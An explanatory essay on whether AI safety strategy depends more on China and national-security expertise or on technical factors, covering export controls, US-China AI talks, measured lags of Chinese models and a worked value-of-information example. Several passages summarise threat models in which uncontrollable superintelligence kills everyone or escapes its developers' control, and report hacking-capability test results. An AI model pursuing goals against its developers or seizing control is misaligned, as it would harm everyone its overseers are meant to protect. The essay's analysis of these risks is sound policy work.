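# How Much China and National-Security Expertise AI Safety Strategy Requires

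## What kinds of expertise are in question, and how the question arose

AI safety strategy is reasoning about which government or company policies would most reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Much of it concerns China, the main competitor of the United States in AI, and much of it concerns armies, intelligence services and treaties. Strategists disagree about how well they need to know these subjects. China expertise means knowing the country's language, politics, bureaucracy and technology industry well enough to interpret Chinese sources and predict official behaviour. National-security expertise means a working knowledge of how militaries, intelligence services, export-control offices and arms-control negotiators operate. Some strategists think that most of the answers depend instead on the technical trajectory, which is how AI capabilities, computing power and alignment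 difficulty (how hard it is to make AI systems do what their developers intend) change over time.

### One decision and its premises

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation, and wants a government agency to be able to extend the wait. Amodei was writing about American law, but suppose the White House had to decide whether to offer Beijing the same rule as a joint limit on companies in both countries.

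Some of the premises behind such an offer are about technology. AI systems must be near the point where they could build their successors without people. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile summary of Amodei's essay, reports his view that today's systems cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. Two or three months must also be long enough for researchers to learn something important about a new model. And waiting alone must put a country at a disadvantage, or it would have no need of a joint rule. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the wait delayed each new model by its full length, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead in a single generation. This calculation requires no knowledge of China, but the size of the lead is an estimate that depends on what Chinese laboratories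 have.

Other premises are about China. Beijing would have to want the rule, or want something that Washington could give in exchange. At a forum in Hong Kong soon after the essay appeared, Gao Wen answered calls for a slowdown by saying "Development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He also said that restrictions should target systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is fairly close to a rule about self-improving AI. An American official could read his remarks as a refusal or as an opening. To decide which, she would have to know how much influence his committee has and whether he was speaking only for himself.

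The rule also involves security institutions, because each country would need to check that the other was keeping it. Verification would be difficult because the rule restricts what a company does with a finished model, and from outside, a data centre doing permitted work may look just like one doing forbidden work. Either inspectors would have to go in, which the security services of both countries may resist, or each government would have to rely on its spies. Washington would also have to want an international rule. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, at the same November gathering in Shenzhen where President Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Whether Washington would want such a rule is a question about American politics,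 which neither engineers nor China specialists are specially qualified to judge.

### Six kinds of knowledge

"Expertise" in this debate covers at least six skills, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

The most obvious kind of expertise is reading Chinese. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* that an English speaker studying full-time can become conversationally fluent in six to 18 months, but that the formal written language takes at least several years. Small errors can be embarrassing. One possible Chinese rendering of "existential risk" is very close to the name of a computer game. But some of what people credit to language skill is the habit of looking up the other side's account. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said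 they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets his statement beside a report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried Xinhua's version in English, so someone who read no Chinese could have compared the two accounts.

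Knowing which agency decides what is a different skill. China's commerce ministry announced the first AI dialogue of 2026, which took place inside a round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as the chairs. An outsider might have expected diplomats or defence officials to lead talks on dangerous AI. The skill applies to Washington as well. In November Bessent complained of delays at the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, in restricting exports of certain chips to China, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Anyone hoping to change American chip policy that month had to know which of the two men was delaying it.

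Knowledge of the Chinese AI and chip industry bears mostly on compute governance, the use of control over advanced chips and data centres to influence who can build powerful AI. Governments do this mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling certain goods, here mainly AI chips and chipmaking equipment, to certain countries or buyers. Some strategists would add on-chip mechanisms, which are features built into a chip that report its location or limit its use. Judging either approach requires knowing how Chinese companies would respond. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the H200, made by the American company Nvidia, is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence, and that they have ordered few. Bessent explained that China is trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably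 many years behind. An industry specialist would check both claims, and would ask whether the buyers do not want the H200 or their own government discourages them from buying it, since the two cases call for different American policies.

Expertise in intelligence and counterintelligence matters because someone can steal a trained model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, and has begun to confine its most sensitive work to computing clusters with tightly restricted access. A degree in machine learning does not prepare someone to judge whether these measures would stop a state intelligence service. Capabilities can also spread in other ways. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. In distillation, a rival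 trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities, without access to its weights.

Strategists who worry about a race often have in mind a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to disarm or coerce a rival state without unacceptable retaliation. Whether AI could produce one depends as much on submarines, missile silos and command networks, which military planners study, as on the AI itself. Their knowledge also helps in interpreting the details of agreements. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether the Shenzhen understanding would require a human to approve a whole operation or to confirm each attack. Someone who has worked on targeting would see immediately that a promise of "human involvement" means very little until the two governments settle this.

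Arms-control negotiators, finally, know how rivals draft commitments that each can verify, and what domestic rules and institutions a government needs before it can comply. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, explained what the channel would need. Both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Whether the channel lasted would depend on how they protected sensitive information. Of these tasks, only setting the threshold and staffing the channel require much knowledge of AI. Negotiators also distinguish Track 1, official talks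 between governments, from Track 2, unofficial talks between experts, where participants can try out ideas that officials are not yet free to raise.

Few people have all this expertise, and governments make it harder to combine. Living in China is a good way to learn the language, the bureaucracy and the industry, but 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* reports a warning from Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a long stay in China or close contact with Chinese nationals could make it harder to get an American security clearance. Without a clearance, a person can learn intelligence practice only from the outside. The US government nevertheless funds some people to gain this kind of experience. The same profile mentions the Boren Awards, which pay for language and cultural study by people who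 hope to work for the federal government and which list China among the preferred destinations.

### Three levels of need

A strategist who says that the field "needs China expertise" could mean that everyone in it should have basic literacy about China. A literate strategist knows that Xinhua is a state news agency and that a member of an advisory committee is not a minister, and she notices when an argument about chips has come to depend on assumptions about the Chinese government. She does not need to read Chinese or predict what the Politburo will do. A few months of reading would probably be enough to learn this.

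A more demanding claim is that strategy teams should include specialists. A specialist on the team is present when her colleagues frame the question, and can tell them if it is the wrong one. The 80,000 Hours guide gives another reason to have experts on the team, which is that organisations in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good, have difficulty using the judgement of a China expert who does not share their way of thinking.

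The least demanding arrangement is to consult specialists when a question comes up. The VOA article on the incident channel is a fair example. It draws on a consultant, two fellows of the Brookings Institution, a former National Security Council official and a researcher at Georgetown, each of whom supplies something the others do not. But specialists consulted this way answer the questions the strategist asks, and may never hear about a mistaken assumption earlier in the strategist's reasoning.

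Which level of expertise is worth having depends on the value of information, meaning how much better a decision is likely to turn out if the person making it learns a given fact first. A fact that would reverse the decision to offer Beijing a joint waiting period has a much higher value than one that would only change the wording of the offer. The right level can also differ from skill to skill. Someone could sensibly want every strategist to know who He Lifeng is, but want only one counterintelligence officer on the team and a translator hired by the hour.

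### From a careers guide to official talks

The question took shape in the effective altruism movement before it reached governments. In February 2018, 80,000 Hours published *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018), a guide written a few months after China announced a plan to lead the world in AI and build a $150 billion industry by 2030. Todd and Tse added "China specialists" to the organisation's priority career paths, arguing that few people in the movement knew much about the country. 80,000 Hours thought it would be useful to have at least ten people with good knowledge within a few years, about four of them working on AI. It defined good knowledge as at least three years of studying the relevant topics or living in China. The topics included AI strategy, foreign policy and Chinese culture, but intelligence practice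 and military planning were not listed separately.

In January 2019 Jason Matheny, who had run a research agency for the US intelligence services, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown with a large grant from a funder close to effective altruism. Its staff translate Chinese documents and analyse AI as a national-security issue, mainly for policymakers in Washington.

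In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Control over computing power, which strategists could until then discuss mostly as a possibility, was now American policy, and a wrong guess about how Beijing would respond could do damage. The rules have kept changing. On 16 November 2026 the department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. According to Head Topics, the aim is to stop Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in third countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

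Official talks came later and have been limited. American and Chinese officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the two governments announced a standing dialogue in September 2026, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls the "AI Dialogue". Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that the status of the dialogue was unclear by December.

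There are two positions on how much this expertise should matter to strategists. The first is that the main conclusions of AI safety strategy depend on how Chinese officials and security institutions behave, and that people without working knowledge of them will often get those conclusions wrong. Effective Thesis' *Great Power Coordination* takes this position on coordination between states, arguing that finding effective strategies requires a good understanding of each country's norms, incentives and institutions.

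The other view is that the main conclusions about strategy follow from how hard AI systems are to control, how fast they improve and who has the computing power. On this view, knowledge of China and of security institutions helps governments and companies carry out a strategy but seldom changes which strategy is right.

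## Two arguments about what determines strategy, and a test to decide between them

People who think technology settles the main strategic questions reason in different ways, and some recommend opposite policies. Some want every country to stop building the most advanced AI, while others want the United States to get as far ahead as it can. They agree that a strategist could work out the answer without knowing much about China's government.

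### If nobody can control superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the simplest argument of this sort in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to give such a system the goals its developers intend, and that a system with other goals would end up killing everyone. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* quotes their central claim, which begins, "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence".

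If this argument is right, no one would keep control of superintelligence, so it makes no difference which country builds it. That would remove a reason people often give for racing, which is that superintelligence would be worse under Chinese control than under American control. A strategist who accepts the argument has no reason to study what Chinese leaders would do with the technology.

Whether to accept the book's thesis is mostly a technical question. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objects that the thesis depends on three questions the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Only the last has much to do with governments, and military experience may not help much with the other two. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was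 the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction. But in an endorsement on the book's website (*Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*), he says that his doubt may be a failure of imagination and that the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration.

The words "anywhere on the planet" also limit what the argument can settle. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes what Yudkowsky and Soares want as unprecedented collective action, and on their premises a halt that left out China would not save anyone. So a strategist could know she wants a worldwide halt without knowing anything about China, but she would need to know a great deal about China to achieve one.

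*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race without assuming that control is impossible. It starts from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. But if both are true, a country losing the race has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes, and the leader has a strong reason to hurry past safety problems. The paper concludes that racing would raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and would endanger liberal democracy.

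Their second assumption takes the place of knowledge about China. A China specialist might object that Chinese leaders would attack only if they believed superintelligence was close and knew how far ahead the Americans were, and that rationality alone guarantees neither. The first assumption is also open to doubt. The LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race* calls the idea of decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined".

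### If the leader's head start decides

Others argue from the speed of AI research. If AI systems did nearly all of this research, the leading company would improve faster than its rivals, and its better AI would widen its lead further. Within months, it might be so far ahead that diplomats would have no time to affect the result. On this view, the important facts are who is ahead when research is automated, and by how much.

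In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a detailed fictional scenario. They offer it as a prediction, not advice. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, though they expected that things would probably take somewhat longer. In the story, by mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. Beijing starts to merge its AI companies' research into one project. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model. DeepCent then has nearly the same AI as OpenBrain but progresses only half as fast because it has fewer chips.

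By August DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's AI now speeds up its research on algorithms 25 times, and DeepCent's AI speeds up its own ten times, so each month OpenBrain's lead grows by what would be 15 months of progress without AI. China's diplomats approach the Americans about an arms-control treaty and get nowhere.

The story contains a lot about Chinese politics. China's leader has long been suspicious of software companies and changes his mind in 2026. His intelligence agencies think they may get only one chance to steal a model, and have to choose when to take it. Different choices would have left DeepCent further behind or a little closer, but with so few chips it would probably still have been behind. The treaty fails because Washington prefers to increase its lead, which has little to do with Beijing. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman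 AIs Compete for Control?*, treats China similarly. DeepCent is more than six months behind, "a lifetime in the AI world", until it steals an American model.

### If computing power decides

Training and running advanced AI takes enormous numbers of chips, and promising that China will lead the world in AI doesn't supply them. Chips are also easier to count than intentions are to judge. So it may be better to use Chinese companies' supply of computing power to forecast what they will be able to build. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts that supply at about a sixteenth of America's.

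One way to check this is to compare the actual American lead with the lead that chips alone would predict. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times as much computing power for training should put American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute found a lead of about six and a half months and attributed the difference to Chinese companies' distillation of American models. The article is a second-hand summary on a trading website, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

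If they are roughly right, chip counts predict which country leads, but about half of the lead depends on how well American companies stop others from copying their models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The argument from speed depends on the size of the American lead, which several groups measured in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index and compares open-weight models with closed ones. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, but the strongest ones in its data come from Chinese companies. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looks for the earlier American model that a Chinese one most resembles, as it did for a Beijing company's model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,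 and a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also covers only hacking.

| Source | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | General index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
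| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. But AISI warned that the result covers only hacking and does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

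The lag tends to look longer on tests that developers have not seen. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. GLM-5.2's developer placed the model above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at coding, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July, shows how much the measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. It beat Anthropic's recent flagship in a general ranking of text models, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, put it significantly below the newest American models. According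 to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it scored 32.2% at turning software flaws into working attacks, against 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

A gap expressed as a percentage can also mislead. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Heffernan gives 2.7% for March, based on scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Such scores are usually interpreted to mean that voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. A company can use that to understand its customers, but a strategist can't work out from it how many months China needs to catch up.

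Four to eight months is a reasonable summary of the tests in the table, but they cover only models the testers could get. Either country may have better models that it has not released.

### What this lead does to the argument from speed

Whether such a lead would be decisive depends on how long the final stage of AI development takes. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms every human programmer in March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later, in December. A company four to eight months behind would have an AI that outperforms every human programmer between July and November, before OpenBrain reached superintelligence. For a while, both countries would have AI that could do much of its own research.

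But Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the change could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so instead of nine months it could take anywhere from less than two months to almost four years. If it takes two months, a leader four months ahead finishes before its rival starts, and there is no time to negotiate a treaty. If it takes four years, a lead of a few months matters much less, and both governments have time to bargain, steal or build more data centres. The measured gap is therefore compatible with the argument from speed but is far from proof of it.

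The calculation assumes that the company behind moves as fast as the one in front did, which it may not. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes between how long ago the leader was where the follower is now and how long the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. The tests in the table measure the first, but the second can be much longer when AI is speeding up research. If OpenBrain had worked at 25 times normal speed throughout its two-month lead, it would have made 50 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent, at ten times normal speed, would need five months to make the same progress. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the real lead may already be growing for this reason.

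With a lead of this size, even the short wait that Amodei proposed would hurt a country that waited alone. Someone who believes the leader's head start decides everything would find the wait hard to accept unless China waited too, and whether China would is not a technical question.

### The case for expertise

The 80,000 Hours career guide starts from the fact that everyone benefits when a country makes its AI safer, but only that country loses out by going slower. Each country therefore does too little to make its AI safe, and each may cut corners to get ahead of the others. Solving this problem may take more international coordination than governments have ever managed. The guide expects coordination between the United States and China to take deliberate effort, because the two are rivals for power and their leaders disagree about values and about legitimate uses of technology. People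 who understand both countries could help them coordinate.

The guide lists four conditions for someone in this career to have a large effect. She must be in a position to influence important decisions when governments or companies make them, and she must have the judgement and expertise to push those decisions in a good direction. AI must bring major dangers or benefits, and the coordination problem must be one that people can solve but that will not solve itself. According to the guide, it is somewhat unlikely that all four will hold, and the median person on this path can expect to have little impact. (If each condition independently had an even chance, the chance of all four holding would be one in 16.) The guide still recommends the path to people who suit it, because the effect could be very large when the conditions do hold.

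Even the guide's argument for China expertise depends on some technical premises being true, because two of its conditions are not about how well anyone knows China. How dangerous AI is depends mainly on the technology, and whether coordination is possible depends partly on how much a country would gain by developing advanced AI first.

People who favour expertise can make the same reply in the other direction, because the American lead is partly the work of governments. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Chinese theft could suddenly shorten the lead, as it does in *AI 2027*, and if companies kept their best models secret, outsiders could no longer measure the lead. Anyone who plans around a six-month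 lead is therefore forecasting what officials in both countries will do. Still, much of that forecast concerns Washington, and someone who doesn't read Chinese can predict the effect of an American export rule fairly well. China expertise matters most for the part that depends on how Beijing responds.

Expertise can also get rid of bad reasons for racing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks this is because Americans judge the race by more than the measured gap. They hear that China has some other advantage and conclude that no lead is safe, though many such claims confuse what China hopes to do with what it has done, or have little to do with the most advanced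 models. Only someone who knows the Chinese industry can tell which claims are wrong. If Qian is right, policymakers need this knowledge before they can weigh the technical facts properly.

### Would the answer change the decision?

Neither argument has to be right about every decision. Knowledge of China is worth having for a particular decision only if something the strategist might plausibly learn would change her choice of policy.

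The numbers in this example are invented. A government can race ahead or negotiate. There is a 0.7 probability that Beijing will race whatever the government does, and a 0.3 probability that it will reciprocate restraint. Higher payoffs mean better outcomes.

| Policy | Beijing races regardless (0.7) | Beijing reciprocates (0.3) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ahead | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| Negotiate | 40 | 80 | 52 |

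The expected result of racing is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57, and that of negotiating is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52, so without advice the government should race. If it could find out for certain what Beijing would do, it would race in the first case and negotiate in the second, for an expected result of 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 = 66, which is nine points higher than racing without advice.

Real advisers make mistakes, so suppose one is right 75% of the time, whether Beijing would reciprocate or race. She will predict reciprocity 40% of the time, correctly in 22.5% of all cases and wrongly in 17.5%. After that prediction, the chance that Beijing will reciprocate is 22.5/40, or about 56%, and negotiating is worth 62.5 points, compared with about 54 for racing. When she predicts a race, the government should race and can expect 58.75. Overall it can expect 0.4 × 62.5 + 0.6 × 58.75 = 60.25, so her advice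 is worth 3.25 points.

In this example, an adviser who is right 60% of the time doesn't help the government decide. Negotiating is the better choice only if the chance of reciprocity is above 40%, and when she predicts reciprocity the chance rises only to about 39%, so the government would race whatever she predicted. She would have to be right about 61% of the time to change the decision.

A good record is not enough either. An adviser who always predicted that Beijing would race would be right 70% of the time, but the government was already going to race. A useful adviser has to distinguish the cases where Beijing would race from the cases where it would not.

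Suppose instead that racing gives 5 whatever Beijing does, because nobody can control what the winner builds, and negotiating gives 20 if Beijing races and 60 if it reciprocates. Negotiating is better in both cases, so even a perfect prediction of Beijing's behaviour would not change the choice. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this view. Or suppose that racing gives 80 if Beijing races and 85 if it reciprocates, because the leader wins quickly and safely, while negotiating gives 40 if Beijing races and 75 if it reciprocates. Racing is then better in both cases, and again the prediction would not change the choice. Someone who was sure of the argument from speed, and also sure that the winner could control its AI, might hold this view.

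A policy can also be the better choice in both cases because it has so little effect on the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt. If that is true of a particular rule, and the rule makes AI safer, the United States should adopt it whatever China does.

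Few strategists should be certain which set of payoffs is right, though, and this uncertainty makes Beijing's choice matter again. Suppose a strategist thinks the payoffs on which racing is disastrous and those on which it succeeds are equally likely to be right. Her average payoff from racing is then 42.5 if Beijing races and 45 if it reciprocates, while her average payoff from negotiating is 30 if Beijing races and 67.5 if it reciprocates. She should now race if Beijing races and negotiate if it reciprocates. Learning what Beijing would do is worth 6.75 points to her. Learning which technical view is correct is worth twice as much, 13.5 points, and would make the answer to the China question worthless again. But the technical question may be much harder to answer before the decision is due, in which case the China question is the better one to study.

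The example also leaves out policies the government has not thought of. It might offer to slow down if Beijing does too, and keep racing until it gets a reply. Suppose this gives 58 if Beijing races regardless, because the offer takes a little time, and 75 if Beijing reciprocates. With the original probabilities, the expected result is 63.1, better than following the adviser who is right 75% of the time. Perfect knowledge of Beijing's intentions would then add only 2.9 points. Specialists may be more useful for designing an offer that Beijing could accept and both sides could check than for predicting how Beijing will behave.

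## What China's leaders want from AI, and what reading Chinese sources changes

American arguments for racing usually claim that China is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists some of the Americans who want to get there first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. OpenAI has argued that some regulations, such as those on using copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances in the race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan describes winning as "imperative". These arguments are much weaker if China is not racing, and counting chips is not enough to find out whether it is.

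### What two American texts cited

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known arguments for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay on China, *The free world must prevail*, he argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that China could still get it first. Most of his evidence concerns what China can do. Its factories can make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100, and he estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B is only two to three times worse value for money than an equivalent Nvidia chip. In a decade China has built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He admits that Chinese models at best matched those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thinks security at the leading laboratories is so poor that Chinese spies could steal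 the key algorithms or the model weights.

He says much less about what Chinese leaders want. The only sign of official thinking about AI he mentions, in a footnote, is the premier's apparent worry about dependence on American open-source models. He lists the Communist Party's record in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, its surveillance and its threats against Taiwan, but these are reasons to fear what it would do with superintelligence, not evidence that it is building it. He writes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and describes what to expect if and when the party "wakes up to AGI". He predicted that China would race once AI became impressive enough, and he wanted the United States to plan on that assumption, but he did not claim that China was already racing in 2024.

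In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. This was the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report. AI and data-centre companies would get long-term contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority rating.

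The chapter cites plenty of Chinese evidence. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo beat the best Chinese player at Go, China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to bring digital technology into the rest of the economy. Government departments aimed to raise the country's total computing power from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 in 2025. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The third phase of the main state-backed chip fund raised $47.5 billion, and the government had put roughly $6.2 billion into a project to build data centres in western China.

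All this is good evidence that Beijing wants a large AI industry and does not want to depend on foreign chips, but poor evidence that it is trying to build AGI. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report's nearly 800 pages for support. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that AGI comes up only a handful of times, always where the commission recommends that the United States build it. He also converts the 2017 plan's target for the size of the industry in 2030 to about $190 billion in today's money, less than the $224 billion that one forecast gives for the American AI market that year. A government that expected to own the most powerful technology in history would presumably have set a higher target, but the plan predates ChatGPT by five years,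 so it can't show what Chinese officials want now.

The commission specializes in China, but that did not prevent the problem. Lovely found basic technical mistakes in the report, including references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and a description of OpenAI as "a closed model". The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which are two different standards. Its staff knew the Chinese industrial plans well but seem to have known less about the technology they wanted Congress to fund.

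### How to read the "AI Plus" plan

Li's initiative became a formal plan, usually called "AI Plus", in August 2025. A specialist would start with its heading. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), a translation by Georgetown's CSET, lists the plan as document no. 11 of 2025 from the State Council, China's cabinet, addressed to every provincial government and every ministry and commission under the council. CSET notes that the State Council settled the text on 21 August and published it on 26 August. A plan that the cabinet issues in its own name to everyone below it carries more weight than one from a single ministry, and far more than a speech by an adviser.

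The type of document also matters, because "opinions" (*yijian*) are guidance, not law. Superiors use them to tell lower officials what they want, and leave those officials to write their own plans. So the heading is strong evidence of what the cabinet wants, but a reader has to look for targets, money and further documents to learn how far anyone will act on it.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) reports that under AI Plus, the "penetration rate" of intelligent devices and AI agents should pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and that by 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". Chinese numerical targets deserve some weight, since the USCC cites a South China Morning Post claim that by April 2024 China had met or exceeded 86% of those in "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015. It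 is therefore informative that the headline numbers in AI Plus measure how widely people use AI, not how capable it becomes. They are also rather vague, because 70% is easy to reach if a phone with an AI assistant counts as an intelligent device, but very ambitious if the figure counts only people who use AI agents at work.

The plan is vaguer about money. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, summarises it as promising stronger fiscal and financial support, a large role for state capital and encouragement for patient private investors, but lists no amounts. A specialist would look for amounts in later budgets and discount some of what she found. Three CSET researchers quoted by the USCC found that most government guidance funds, which mix state and private capital, "fail to live up to their ambitions".

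Further documents followed. CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025) translates a plan for AI in the energy industry, which the national planning commission wrote with the energy regulator. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* translates a plan for factories that includes choosing 1,000 companies as models for the rest. When powerful agencies write their own plans within months, as they did here for putting AI into power stations and factories, they have usually understood that their superiors are serious.

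Translation can also obscure what Chinese sources mean. The translators at CSET warn that *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm), so they have to choose one or write both. An English reader who sees "AI security" may think of hackers when the author meant an AI system that malfunctions, and one who sees "AI safety" may wrongly imagine a Chinese official worrying about misaligned superintelligence. The term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is an even bigger problem, because it can mean AGI in the American sense or just general-purpose AI of the kind that ChatGPT made famous. When the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to its development in April 2023, the translation determined whether the statement read as an early sign of a race to AGI or a comment about chatbots.

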